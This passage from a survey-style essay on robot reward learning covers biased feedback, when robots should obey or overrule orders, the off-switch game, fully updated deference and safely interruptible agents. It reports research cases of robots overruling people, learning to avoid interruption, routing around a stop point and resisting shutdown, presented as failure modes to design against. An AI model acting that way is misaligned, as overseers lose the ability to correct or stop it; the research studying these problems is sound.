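The experiments are more reassuring. In grid worlds and a moon-landing game, the reward error grew gradually as the simulated people became more biased. The researchers also recorded ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. As the researchers changed the robot's model step by step from near-perfect play to the players' actual behaviour, the robot's estimate of the pad's position improved steadily. But the unknown reward was a single number in each test, and the model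 improved by moving straight towards the truth. A more accurate model doesn't always help, since Milli and Dragan's predicted behaviour better but brought no improvement.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because two rewards can have almost identical parameters but lead to opposite preferences, or have very different parameters but lead to the same preferences. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance between 0 and 1 that is zero only when two rewards rank all policies the same way. By this measure, no behavioural model that varies continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee an error below 1 when behaviour differs even slightly from what the model predicts.

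A person who is almost indifferent between two paths shows why. If she prefers the low path by 0.001, then at β = 1 she picks it 50.025 percent of the time. If she prefers the high path by 0.001, she picks the low one 49.975 percent of the time. A tiny disturbance is therefore enough to make one preference look like its opposite. But by her own reward, she loses only 0.001 from the mistake. The distance doesn't reflect how small this loss is because it first rescales both rewards to the same size, so the theorem is more alarming for ranking than for regret.

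Their result on discounting is harder to dismiss. Adding dΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′, where d is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state, does not change a person's preferences between policies. The additions cancel along every path, so no behaviour can reveal them. But they cancel only if d is correct. If the robot assumes 0.91 and the true value is 0.90, a state with Φ = 1,000 adds an unwanted reward of 10. Φ can be arbitrarily large, so even a tiny error in d can produce a reward almost unrelated to the true one. A similar problem arises if the robot is slightly wrong about how actions change the world.

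These examples work only if the hypothesis space contains such strange rewards. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the space might avoid them, as long as it still includes the true reward. A cup robot with three well-chosen features and bounded weights can represent few such rewards, but a large neural network may be able to represent many.

### People who are still learning what they prefer

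The Boltzmann model also assumes that people know how good their options are. Someone using a film service may try several genres before discovering that she likes thrillers, so her early choices are weak evidence of her taste. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies what an observer can infer about such a person, whose preferences are fixed but who discovers them only by trying things.

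What an observer can infer from a person who is still learning her own preferences depends on how she learns. If the observer knows only that her average regret shrinks towards zero, it can find out what she likes best. It can predict that her latest choice is her favourite, and in the simplest setting its total regret will then exceed hers by at most 1. But no method can reliably recover how much she likes the other options. For example, if she has settled on thrillers, her choices may never show whether she likes comedies almost as much or much less.

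If she is a Boltzmann chooser whose estimates of her own rewards gradually become accurate, the observer can also recover how strong her preferences are. It finds the reward that predicts the choice frequencies seen so far. Suppose she picks at random 20 times and then chooses the option that is better by one unit 73 percent of the time. The observer estimates the difference as 0.78 after 100 choices and 0.98 after 1,000. The effect of the early mistakes shrinks, but the observer needs to know β and have a long record.

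A robot arm receives few corrections, and they often come from someone who is still learning to use it. This is a reason to give later corrections more weight than earlier ones. A Kalman filter that does not allow for drift in the person's preferences does not do this.

### Feedback that is informative in only some situations

Human error may be concentrated in certain situations. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, analyses comparisons in which a share h of situations is hard. Two possible worlds differ only in which action is better there. In hard situations, each answer carries a slight signal of size ε about which world is real, and elsewhere the answers are coin flips. If confusing the worlds costs L on average, then after n situations every learner's expected loss, in at least one of the worlds, is no less than

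(L/4) exp(−nhκ), with κ = 4ε artanh(2ε) ≈ 8ε²

The exponential describes how fast this minimum falls. The number of situations required is proportional to 1/(hε²), so it doubles if hard situations are half as common and quadruples if the signal is half as strong.

Gaikwad then adds an oracle that flags the hard situations. The learner asks only about those and takes a majority vote, which brings the expected loss down to a target η within about

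log(L/η) / (2hε²)

situations. This depends on h and ε in the same way as the lower bound, but the person has to answer only in the flagged situations. With h = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and a target of one tenth of L, the learner goes through about 2,300 situations and asks 115 questions. A plain majority vote over all situations, without the flag, would need about 46,000 answers for the same guarantee, because most of them are noise. The lower bound for a learner without the flag is only 226 situations, so the theorems leave open how much of the saving a cleverer method could achieve by itself. A flag that catches half of the hard situations doubles the number the learner must go through.

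Gaikwad presents this as a result about systematically biased feedback, but the mathematics describes a milder problem. Under the paper's definition, answers favour the better action in one world and the worse action in the other. Since the better action also differs between the worlds, the answers would be identical in both, and neither more questions nor a flag could tell the worlds apart. The proof of the second result works only if the answers lean slightly towards the better action in both worlds, which makes them weak evidence but not misleading. The paper also describes simulations but doesn't report their results. It therefore supports directing questions to situations where answers are informative, but it doesn't show that a flag lets a learner overcome answers that consistently mislead.

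### Why lowering β does not correct a bias

Like a smaller learning rate, a lower β helps with random errors but not with consistent ones. Skalse and Abate (2022) showed that, with unlimited data, a Boltzmann learner identifies the right behaviour for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often, even if their mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann formula. The guarantee fails once a worse action becomes the person's most frequent choice.

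Suppose a bias makes someone choose the worse of two paths 60 percent of the time. On average, each choice then moves the logarithm of the robot's odds by 0.2β in the wrong direction. The robot becomes 99 percent sure that the worse path is better after about 5 choices if it assumes β = 5, after 23 if it assumes β = 1, and after 230 if it assumes β = 0.1. A lower β gives the robot more time to notice that something is wrong, but its belief still moves toward the wrong answer.

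Ghosal and colleagues found the same limit when they simulated biased people. Estimating β reduced regret for people who were short-sighted or who focused on the most intense moments of an experience, but not for people who were too optimistic or pessimistic. Even where it helped, a learner given the actual bias often did much better. For extremely short-sighted people, the Boltzmann model could fit their behaviour very well, but almost every reward fitted equally well, so one could not tell from the fit that the inference had failed.

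*Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly modeling a person as Boltzmann-rational harmed reward learning far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, there is a small reward nearby and a larger one further off. A person who looks at most four steps ahead sees only the nearby reward and goes to it. A learner that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the distant reward can't be worth much more, and it becomes more confident each time she repeats her choice.

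To correct a bias, the robot needs either a model of that bias, like the one used to train StROL, or input that the bias affects differently. For example, someone who looks only a few steps ahead while steering may still choose well between two complete paths, because she can see where both end.

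## Obeying a correction without learning from it

A correction is both evidence about a person's preferences and a request for something to happen now. When the woman in the cup example pushes the arm away from her body, the robot can do what she asks, change its weights, do both, or do neither.

| | The robot changes its weights | The robot keeps its weights |
|---|---|---|
| **The arm yields** | It moves away from her, then carries the cup lower on this trip and later ones | It moves away from her while she pushes, then returns to its path |
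| **The arm resists** | It stays close to her and carries the cup lower afterwards | It stays close to her and carries the cup as before |

When a person pushes a robot arm under impedance control, the arm yields only while she is pushing and learns nothing from the correction. A robot that uses the naive update also yields, but it learns from the correction.

Any of the four can be the right response. If she wants the cup lower, the robot should yield and learn. If she wants it farther from her body and the robot has no feature for that distance, it should yield but leave its weights unchanged. If she pushes so hard that the cup would hit the table, the robot should stop short of the table but still learn that she wants the cup lower. And if someone bumps the arm while it is pouring coffee, it should hold steady and learn nothing.

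### When inference beats obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) compares robots that follow orders with robots that act on their own estimates of a person's reward. In its model, the person knows her reward weights and the robot doesn't. In each round she orders an action, sometimes the wrong one because she is noisily rational, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. A blindly obedient robot always does. An inferring robot estimates the weights from all her orders, including the latest, and takes the action that scores best under that estimate. Its autonomy advantage is how much more reward it earns on average than it would by following the order.

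In the simplest case, she faces the same two options in every round, one better by one unit of reward, and the inferring robot does whatever she has ordered most often. Its advantage depends on how often her orders are right:

| Orders so far | Advantage if she is right 73% of the time | Advantage if she is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
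| No limit | 0.27 | 0.40 |

A less reliable person leaves more room for improvement, but the robot takes longer to work out what she wants. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten features.

They also proved that a robot with a correct model, acting on the mean of its belief about the weights, never does worse on average than an obedient one. It follows every order only if the person never makes mistakes. Any robot that infers the weights must sometimes disobey to have an advantage over the obedient robot. As its estimate approaches the truth, that advantage approaches the maximum, and the robot follows the person's orders only when they are the best available.

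### When the robot's features are wrong

Suppose the cup robot's only feature is height above the table, and it can choose a low, a middle or a high path. The woman orders the middle path because the other two pass close to her. The high path scores best if the robot gives height a positive weight, and the low path scores best if the weight is negative. No weight makes the middle path better than both, so the robot overrules her no matter how often she repeats the order.

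In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some earned less than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with the right features, but still did better than a blindly obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. That choice favours obedience, but extra features also make a missing one harder to detect, as the work on demonstrations showed.

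How a robot estimates the weights also affects whether it obeys. A maximum-likelihood robot uses no prior and picks the weights that make the human's orders most probable. If the limit on the length of the weight vector is high enough, this robot follows the human's first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice. A robot with a prior may overrule even the first order. A wrong β can also change the actions of a robot with a prior, but not those of the maximum-likelihood robot.

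Milli and colleagues use the first of these properties to test whether the robot has the right features. For an initial period, the robot obeys every order. It also estimates the weights from each order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action using that estimate. If the features are right, the two actions should nearly always match. If they often differ, the robot stays obedient permanently. Otherwise, it starts acting on its estimates. When features were missing, a robot with a trial period of ten orders did better than one that acted on its estimates from the start. The two did equally well when no features were missing.

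The test detects many missing features more reliably than a few. With ten random options and a robot that models only one feature, only the options with the highest and lowest values of that feature can ever be best, so an order given for unrelated reasons fails the test 80 percent of the time. If the robot models nine features out of ten, each option is best under some set of weights, so every order passes and the test never detects the missing feature.

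*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes another failure, in which the robot records two different actions as one. Suppose a cup robot doesn't distinguish setting a cup down from dropping it the last few centimetres. It watches someone order the cup to be set down on ten occasions, predicts every order correctly, and then drops the cup.

### The off-switch game

The model in *Should Robots be Obedient?* leaves the robot free to ignore orders. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when a robot would choose to let a person stop it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure how much the action is worth to her. If she always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is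 never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through a version based on Stuart Russell's example of an assistant considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The assistant treats every value in some range as equally likely. The last column of the table shows how often Alice can answer wrongly before asking her stops being worthwhile.

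| Possible value to Alice | Book at once | Ask and obey | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

The second assistant is 90 percent sure that Alice would like the hotel, so it gains little from asking her, and a small chance of a wrong answer outweighs that gain. If it were completely certain, it would ask only if Alice never made mistakes.

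For a robot whose belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the benefit of waiting is

σ² × (average sensitivity) − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot)

Sensitivity is how much the probability that she allows the action rises as the action gets better for her. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch were triggered at random, for example by lightning. The robot therefore does better to wait when it is uncertain and her decisions depend on what is good for her. These conditions don't always hold. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

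Making the robot as uncertain as possible makes it less useful. In the researchers' simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty did more damage when the robot had more actions to choose from. However, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot with no uncertainty will disable its off switch when dealing with people who make mistakes.

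Neth also distinguishes listening to a person from obeying them. If Alice's answer is wrong 2 percent of the time, asking her and obeying is worth 39.7 to the second assistant, while asking her and then deciding for itself is worth 40, because it would book the hotel whatever she said. An agent can therefore have good reason to listen to people and still not do what they ask.

### Uncertainty that the agent acts on

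Assigning a probability to each possible preference is not enough if the robot plans with only the most probable one. An article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, describes a robot that thinks there is a 60 percent chance its user wants a parcel delivered to his home and a 40 percent chance he wants it at his office. Delivering it to the right place is worth 1, and delivering it to the wrong place is worth 0. On the way to the user's home, the robot could pass the restaurant where he is having lunch.

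If the robot plans as if home were certainly the right destination, meeting him looks harmful, because there is a 40 percent chance that he will send it to the office. It would take a detour that gives up as much as 0.4 in reward to avoid him. If it instead aims for whatever he wants, going straight home is worth 0.6 and asking him first is worth 1, so it would give up as much as 0.4 to find him. The naive update also keeps only the most probable weights, but it doesn't lead to such detours, because the robot doesn't plan around future corrections.

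Even an agent that handles its uncertainty properly may eventually have none left. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an agent could avoid being switched off, learn everything it can by observing people, and then act on the result. It would then have no reason to defer, and if it foresaw this, it might resist shutdown from the start. The article accepts that this would be fine if the agent were guaranteed to reach the right answer. But if its initial assumptions lead it to a wrong one, people would need to correct it when it no longer expects to learn from them.

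The argument is about very capable agents, but a simple robot that uses a Kalman filter without drift also becomes harder to correct as it grows more certain.

### Does relevance filtering make this worse?

A confident robot may also dismiss an objection as noise because it conflicts with what the robot believes. Suppose a robot assumes that one input in five is random and that the rest reflect the person's preference nine times out of ten. The person then asks for the high path instead of the low one. If the robot has no idea which path she prefers, the probability that her request is random stays at 20 percent. If it is 95 percent sure that she prefers the low path, the probability rises to 47 percent, and if it is certain, to 56 percent. This reasoning is sound if the robot's confidence is justified, but if that confidence comes from earlier clumsy pushes, the robot discounts the inputs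 that could correct it.

The relevance method largely avoids this problem, because its estimate of wasted effort does not depend on the current weights. The weights do affect the size of the update, though. With the same settings as in the earlier example, a push that lowers the cup leads to these fractions of a full naive update:

| Push | Robot's weight on closeness is −1 | Weight is 0 | Weight is 1 |
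|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Doubtful | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Wasteful | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The robot learns less from a push that contradicts its weights than from one that agrees with them, but the difference is small for an efficient push. A push's clumsiness reduces learning much more than its disagreement with the weights does. The robot also doesn't start learning less from corrections over time, because the method doesn't track uncertainty about the weights.

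The greater risk is that the robot also ignores the request. When the woman pushes the cup away from her body, the filter correctly keeps her push out of the weights, but her objection is real and she may be about to get burned. Bobu and colleagues suggest in their 2020 paper that a robot working close to someone may dismiss corrections it can't explain and carry on with its task. Doing so here would protect what the robot has learned but leave the cup near her.

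### Always obey, but learn selectively

One answer is to apply the discount only to learning. The robot follows each correction fully for the rest of the current task, and uses the probability of relevance only to decide how much to change its weights. The woman who pushes clumsily from the side then gets a lower cup at once instead of after thirty pushes, but she may have to push again on the next trip because the robot has learned almost nothing.

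Carey's calculations show why immediate compliance should not depend on the robot's estimate of the reward. In his game, a risky action is worth 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it always prefers the risky action. The person then loses 50 in 5 percent of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than she can gain in the other cases. Letting her order a shutdown doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey, because the faulty reward function gives it no reason to. If the designer hard-codes obedience to that order, the person can guarantee herself an average of 0.9.

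This works only if the robot can't avoid receiving the order. In another version of Carey's game, the robot can go around the place where a human could stop it, and the faulty robot does. Compensating the robot for the reward it loses by shutting down is unreliable, because it will still go around if that route offers even slightly more reward. Carey recommends a small, separately checked module that can override the rest of the system, combined with a design that gives the robot no incentive to remove the module.

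*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows how a learning agent can develop this kind of avoidance by itself. In its example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, which is more important. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, someone has to switch it off and carry it in. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the job, it learns to stay indoors.

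Their solution is to override the robot's actions during an interruption but have it learn as if nobody will interrupt it again. Some learning methods already do this. Q-learning rates an action by the best action that could follow it, so a forced stop doesn't lower the rating. Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, so it needs a small change. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly, among those that are not safe in this respect by default.

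Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is already correct, so a robot has nothing to learn from an interruption. That is reasonable when someone interrupts the robot because it is raining. But a robot that treated every correction this way would obey each time and then repeat the same mistake, so it needs a separate way to learn from corrections that reveal a preference.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds the separation into the agent's objective. The objective ranks deference above keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing the task, and no amount of success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. A more accurate estimate of the person's preferences therefore never gives the agent a reason to resist her.

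### Where fixed obedience fails

Obeying now and deciding later what to learn is safe only if the robot can undo its actions. If someone pushes the robot's arm so that coffee will spill onto a laptop, leaving the reward weights unchanged doesn't prevent the damage. Suppose 95 percent of a person's orders are right and gain 1 each, while the rest each cause permanent damage of 100. Obeying then yields an average of 0.95 − 5 = −4.05 per order, even though most of the orders are right.

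The robot's own plans can have lasting effects too. Neth borrows Russell's example of a climate plan that would turn the sky permanently orange. A robot that is confident in such a plan and doubts people's answers may go ahead without asking. Designers could therefore require permission before irreversible actions, and make orders to stop easier to give than orders to act. Stopping can also be dangerous, as it can be for a car on a motorway, so the robot needs a safe way to stop as well as a rule requiring it to stop.

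Fixed obedience also fails when people correct each other. If one person pushes the cup down and another pushes it back up, a robot that obeys both fully will move it up and down as long as they disagree. Orseau and Armstrong's agent accepts interruptions only in ways its designers have specified, such as a digitally signed message. This keeps strangers from interrupting it but doesn't settle a disagreement between two people who both have permission. Letting either person stop the robot would work when one wants it to stop, but not when both want it to continue at different heights.

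## What to do with input the robot cannot explain

A robot that yields to the woman's push but leaves its weights unchanged helps her only for the moment. It hasn't learned why she pushed, so on the next trip it will carry the cup just as close to her. Bobu and colleagues (2020) say that when β is low under every set of weights, a robot can stop and ask, discard the input, or plan with the remaining uncertainty.

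They suggest that the robot ask about the input when it and the person are working on something together, such as moving an object, and discard the input when it is doing its own task near someone who only steps in now and then. Discarding the input doesn't interrupt her, but she has to repeat the correction on every trip. If a correction takes 10 seconds and answering the robot's questions takes five minutes, asking saves her time only if she would otherwise correct the robot more than 30 times. The robot's owner would therefore do better to answer, but a guest would do better to keep pushing because she will make fewer corrections.

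The robot can plan under uncertainty without asking the person for anything. It chooses the path with the highest expected reward under its belief about θ and β. If an input leaves all the probability on β = 0, the belief about θ does not change, so the robot in effect ignores the input. Bobu and colleagues also suggest multiplying each hypothesis's reward by its β, so that the plan favours whatever the robot is surest about.

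The two versions can differ a good deal. In the earlier example with four combinations, someone demonstrated a path away from her body, and the robot could think only about the table and the laptop. Its plan would divide the weight as follows:

| Basis for the plan | Closeness to the table | Distance from the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the demonstration | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Belief after it, plain average | 0.54 | 0.46 |
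| Belief after it, multiplied by β | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Multiplying by β changes the plan more than the plain average does, even though the robot can't explain the input, so the plain average is the more conservative choice here. The combination "she cares about the table, and β is 3" has a probability of 13 percent, but multiplying by β gives it 30 times as much weight, relative to its probability, as a combination with β = 0.1. With either version, the robot still has no feature for her body, and only more information from her can change that.

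### Asking about a neglected feature

Sometimes the robot has the right feature, but the person's demonstrations give little information about it. The robot in Merker and colleagues' *Robots That Know What to Ask* finds such features by how widely they vary between demonstrations. It then asks the person about them, because wide variation can also mean that the person doesn't care about the feature.

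To decide what to ask about, it compares every possible set U of neglected features:

P(U | spreads) ∝ P(U) × P(spread of feature 1 | U) × … × P(spread of feature n | U)

The earlier demonstrations passed the laptop at 10, 25, 45 and 60 centimetres. Suppose this spread is 20 times as likely if the person neglected the laptop, and the cup's nearly constant tilt is 10 times as likely if she attended to it. If the four possible sets of neglected features are equally probable at first, the robot calculates an 87 percent probability that she neglected only the laptop. The probability is 9 percent that she neglected both features, 4 percent that she neglected neither, and less than 1 percent that she neglected only the tilt.

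The number of sets doubles with each feature, from 16 for four features to 256 for eight, so having a language model remove irrelevant features first also saves computation. The robot then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it.

Someone who concentrates on the laptop in the new demonstrations may let the cup tilt, and a robot that pooled all the data would take this as evidence that tilt doesn't matter. Merker and colleagues therefore use a low β for the laptop and a high β for everything else in the old demonstrations, and the reverse in the new ones. With ten old demonstrations, three new ones, and β values of 0.1 and 1, the new demonstrations initially have 75 percent of the influence on the laptop's weight, compared with 23 percent in a pooled estimate.

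In simulation, a robot arm received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of its four features, and up to five more on request. Asking about the features it had identified led to better rewards than asking about random ones, and came close to the results of a robot told which features the person had neglected. The benefit varied between pairs of features. There was little to gain when the simulated person neglected the table, because paths that did well on the other three features also tended to stay near the table.

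### Twelve people answer the robot

The user study compared three ways for the robot to ask for demonstrations: naming the neglected feature, showing the path it currently rated highest, or simply making the request. Twelve people tried all three on a real robot arm, giving three demonstrations for each of two neglected features. The table gives the change in reward, on a scale where 1 is the full range of reward across the test paths.

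| How the robot asked | Weighting of old and new data | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Named the feature | separate β values | +0.021 |
| Named the feature | equal | −0.017 |
| Showed its current path | equal | −0.016 |
| Gave no guidance | equal | −0.018 |

Extra demonstrations made the reward slightly worse unless the robot weighted them properly. With the separate β values applied to all three ways of asking, the three no longer differed significantly (p ≥ 0.183), so most of the measured gain came from the weighting. Naming the feature still matters because it gives the robot a reason to believe that people were attending to it. When the robot only showed its path, people often worked on the wrong feature.

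The question was also ambiguous. When participants were told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to a person or a laptop, some showed a safe working distance and others moved as far away as they could. For distance from a person, the average hardly changed (0.418, compared with 0.412 without guidance), but the standard deviation between participants rose from 0.022 to 0.099. Merker and colleagues suggest showing the intended behaviour along with the feature's name.

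Naming the feature did not significantly reduce workload. Five of the twelve participants preferred it, and five preferred seeing the robot's path, one of them because it was easier to make a small change to an existing path. The robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't test its diagnosis. The study also didn't test whether a question can distinguish a person who neglected a feature from one who is indifferent to it, since the researchers told everyone that all four features mattered. Merker and colleagues propose asking whether a feature matters before requesting demonstrations, which would spare an indifferent person the work.

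### Choosing a cheaper question

Answering with a demonstration takes a lot of effort. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026) describes a robot that chooses both the situation to ask about and the form of the answer. It can ask a person to approve a move, pick the safer of two moves, correct a move or guide the arm. It groups similar situations and asks more often about groups where recent answers contradicted its predictions. It then favours forms of feedback that have been informative, that the person is likely to give and that take her little effort, with a bonus for forms it has rarely used.

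If a correction teaches the robot three times as much as an approval but takes four times the effort, the robot will start with approvals and switch to corrections once further approvals would teach it little.

Thirty people used the method to teach a robot arm to deliver a toy and a box without hitting fragile objects. Afterwards, the robot's average collision penalty was 3.83, compared with 10.50 when it always asked for demonstrations and 11.55 when it asked about random situations. Choosing the situation therefore mattered at least as much as choosing the form of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues' method, which picks the form of feedback using an estimate of β, had a penalty of 5.00. That comparison is less clear, because the difference of 1.17 is smaller than the standard error of the new method's result (1.21).

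Participants rated approving moves as less work than guiding the arm (2.11 against 2.62 on a seven-point scale, p = 0.026). But a designer who only minimised effort would have chosen the robot that asked about random situations, which had the lowest workload rating of the four and also the highest penalty.

The robot in this study already had features for obstacles and their fragility. The cup robot could not learn to avoid the woman's body, however many approvals it received, if it could not represent its distance from her.

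### Teaching a missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), when β falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it the missing feature through several feature traces. A trace is a movement that starts where the feature is strong and ends where it is weak. The woman would place the arm close to her body and move it away until she felt comfortable, then repeat this from other directions and heights.

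A small neural network learns to turn the raw positions of the arm and the objects into a feature value φ between 0 and 1. Its training data are pairs of points, and the assumed probability that point s has more of the feature than point s′ is

P(s > s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Earlier points on a trace should score higher than later ones. The starting points should all score about the same, and so should the end points. A few movements therefore provide a lot of data. Ten traces of 50 points each give 12,250 ordered pairs and 90 pairs that should match. Since φ stays between 0 and 1, the probability the model gives to an ordering never exceeds 73 percent, so it allows for the hand briefly moving the wrong way.

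The robot adds the new feature with a weight of 0, then uses the push it couldn't explain to update its weights. Suppose the woman's push in the opening example reduced closeness to her body by 0.6 and increased closeness to the table by 0.2. With α = 0.5 and the one-at-a-time rule, the weight on closeness to her body becomes −0.3, and the weight on closeness to the table doesn't change. The robot now carries the cup farther from her and no lower than before.

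The usual alternative to feature traces is to ask for complete demonstrations and learn a reward directly from raw positions. Bobu and colleagues report that feature traces needed less human input and produced rewards that carried over better to new situations, both with an expert on a real arm and with ordinary users in simulation. The researchers still had to help the network by giving it only positions or only orientations at a time, because it learned poorly when it received both and picked up accidental correlations between them.

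The method also relies on β to start the lesson at the right time. If the woman moves the arm away from herself by pressing it efficiently towards the table, β stays high and the robot never asks her to teach the missing feature. If she pushes clumsily to correct the cup's height, it may ask her to teach a feature it already has. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) adds a version in which the person teaches each feature separately, without waiting for a failure, and then demonstrates how to combine them. That takes more work at the beginning, and she has to think of the features herself.

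### Moving the laptop instead of the robot

A trace can also be ambiguous if a cup stands beside the laptop. Ngui and colleagues resolve this case by having the person move the laptop. Their most reliable model uses each object's position relative to the gripper, so moving the laptop 10 centimetres to the left looks the same as moving the gripper 10 centimetres to the right. One network can therefore learn from both kinds of trace.

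Some preferences depend on an object's properties, so a person can't express them by moving the robot's arm. For example, someone might want the robot to avoid a laptop only when the robot is carrying an open cup. Ngui and colleagues gave their models ordinary traces with an open cup and "no preference" traces with a closed one. The feature-expansive method learned the same feature for both cups because its input doesn't include whether a cup is open. The two graph-based models learned almost perfectly that the closed cup didn't matter, although they had done worse than the feature-expansive method when objects were moved.

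Ngui and colleagues collect traces in extended reality, where a person can place a virtual robot above a laptop without risking a spill, or swap an empty cup for a full one. In a real kitchen, some objects are too heavy to move, but the woman could step back from the robot's path until she felt comfortable. That would also be a scene edit, though their tests involved only a laptop and cups.

### Waiting for the next push

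A push may also make sense only together with the next one. In Li and colleagues' study of two arms carrying a grocery bag, a learner that interpreted each push separately sometimes gave the right reward a high probability at first, then lowered it as more corrections arrived. In that case, a robot that stopped to ask after the first push would interrupt the person before she had finished her correction.

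The robot needs the whole sequence of corrections when people cannot fully repair its path. Li and colleagues also asked 15 people to guide simulated robots past a danger zone. With one robot, people could correct the path almost perfectly, so comparing the first and last paths was about as accurate as analysing the whole sequence. With two robots that had to keep a formation, people could move only one at a time, and the simpler comparison became much less accurate.

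The method needs the best sequence of pushes for each candidate reward as a comparison. Finding these sequences is slow, so Li and colleagues do it before the task for a limited set of candidates. If the right reward isn't among them, waiting for more pushes won't help.

### When people step in

The moment at which someone intervenes is further evidence. If an arm passes over a red hole on its way to a blue one and she grabs it just after the red hole, she probably wanted the red one. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested this idea on 3,585 corrections from 120 people who supervised an arm placing shapes into holes. One model predicts when people would intervene for each possible goal, and another uses where they take hold of the arm and which way they first move it. The researchers combine the two:

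P(goal | timing, first movement) ∝ P(timing | goal)^0.8 × P(first movement | goal)^0.2

These exponents give timing a large influence. If the timing favours the red hole by 2 to 1 and the first movement favours the blue one by 4 to 1, the result is 57 percent for red. With equal exponents, it would be 59 percent for blue.

For corrections in the first 90 percent of its path, the robot inferred the goal more accurately from the correction's timing and first movement together than from either alone. When the researchers included the last 10 percent, the combination did worse than the first movement alone, because people who intervene late often take hold of the arm close to the goal. Timing didn't help once the robot knew where the person let go. Timing is therefore most useful for helping the person while she is still making the correction, and adds little to what the robot can learn from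 the finished correction, at least in a task this simple.

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald compare what a robot can learn from its behaviour before an intervention and from the correction that follows. The error in the inferred goal (Kullback–Leibler divergence) was 0.07 when the model compared the corrected and planned paths moment by moment, and 0.70 when it compared them as wholes. A model based on the assumption that the behaviour was getting steadily worse before the intervention had an error of 0.16, but it predicted when people would step in more accurately, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds against 1.2. Using both kinds of evidence worked well for inferring the goal and predicting interventions, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

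The two papers appear to draw on the same 120 people, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Neither has used timing to control a robot. A robot that did so would have to assume how much error people tolerate before they act, and this tolerance varies.

### Interventions depend on what people expect

In the 2025 study of robot competence, Wang and colleagues knew whether each of the robot's plans would have succeeded, so they could count both the corrections people missed and the ones the robot didn't need. The last two rows of the table follow from the rows above them.

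| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that would have failed | 25% | 75% |
| Failing plans that people left uncorrected | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successful plans that people corrected | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Corrections that the robot needed | 77% | 99% |
| Uncorrected plans that would have failed | 1% | 26% |

Almost a quarter of the corrections to the competent robot were unnecessary. With the incompetent robot, nearly every correction was justified, but about a quarter of the plans that people left uncorrected would have failed. A learner that treats silence as approval would therefore learn many bad behaviors from people supervising an incompetent robot. Wang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about silence, reporting that 7.1 percent of uncorrected plans would have failed for the competent robot and 4.1 percent for the incompetent one. These figures are inconsistent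 with the rates of missed and unneeded corrections they report.

People also corrected the competent robot sooner. When the arm took the efficient route, they stepped in with 14 percent of its path remaining, compared with 5 percent for the incompetent robot. When the arm exaggerated its motion to reveal its goal, the figures were 16 and 4 percent. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust a competent robot for longer. They suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Fatigue might also contribute, since the incompetent robot needed help in 48 of its 64 trials.

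People will probably intervene earlier as a robot improves, which complicates any method that learns from when they intervene. A model fitted to their old habits will then misjudge why they intervened. When the robot is incompetent, Wang and colleagues advise giving less weight to what it was doing before the intervention and more to the path the person then showed it.

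## Feedback from many people and from users of language models

When several people teach the same agent, the designer has to decide how far to trust each person as well as each input.

### A trust value for each person

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each person a separate rationality coefficient β and allow it to be negative. People compare pairs of robot movements, and the probability that person k prefers movement A to movement B is

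P(k prefers A) = σ(βₖ(R(A) − R(B)))

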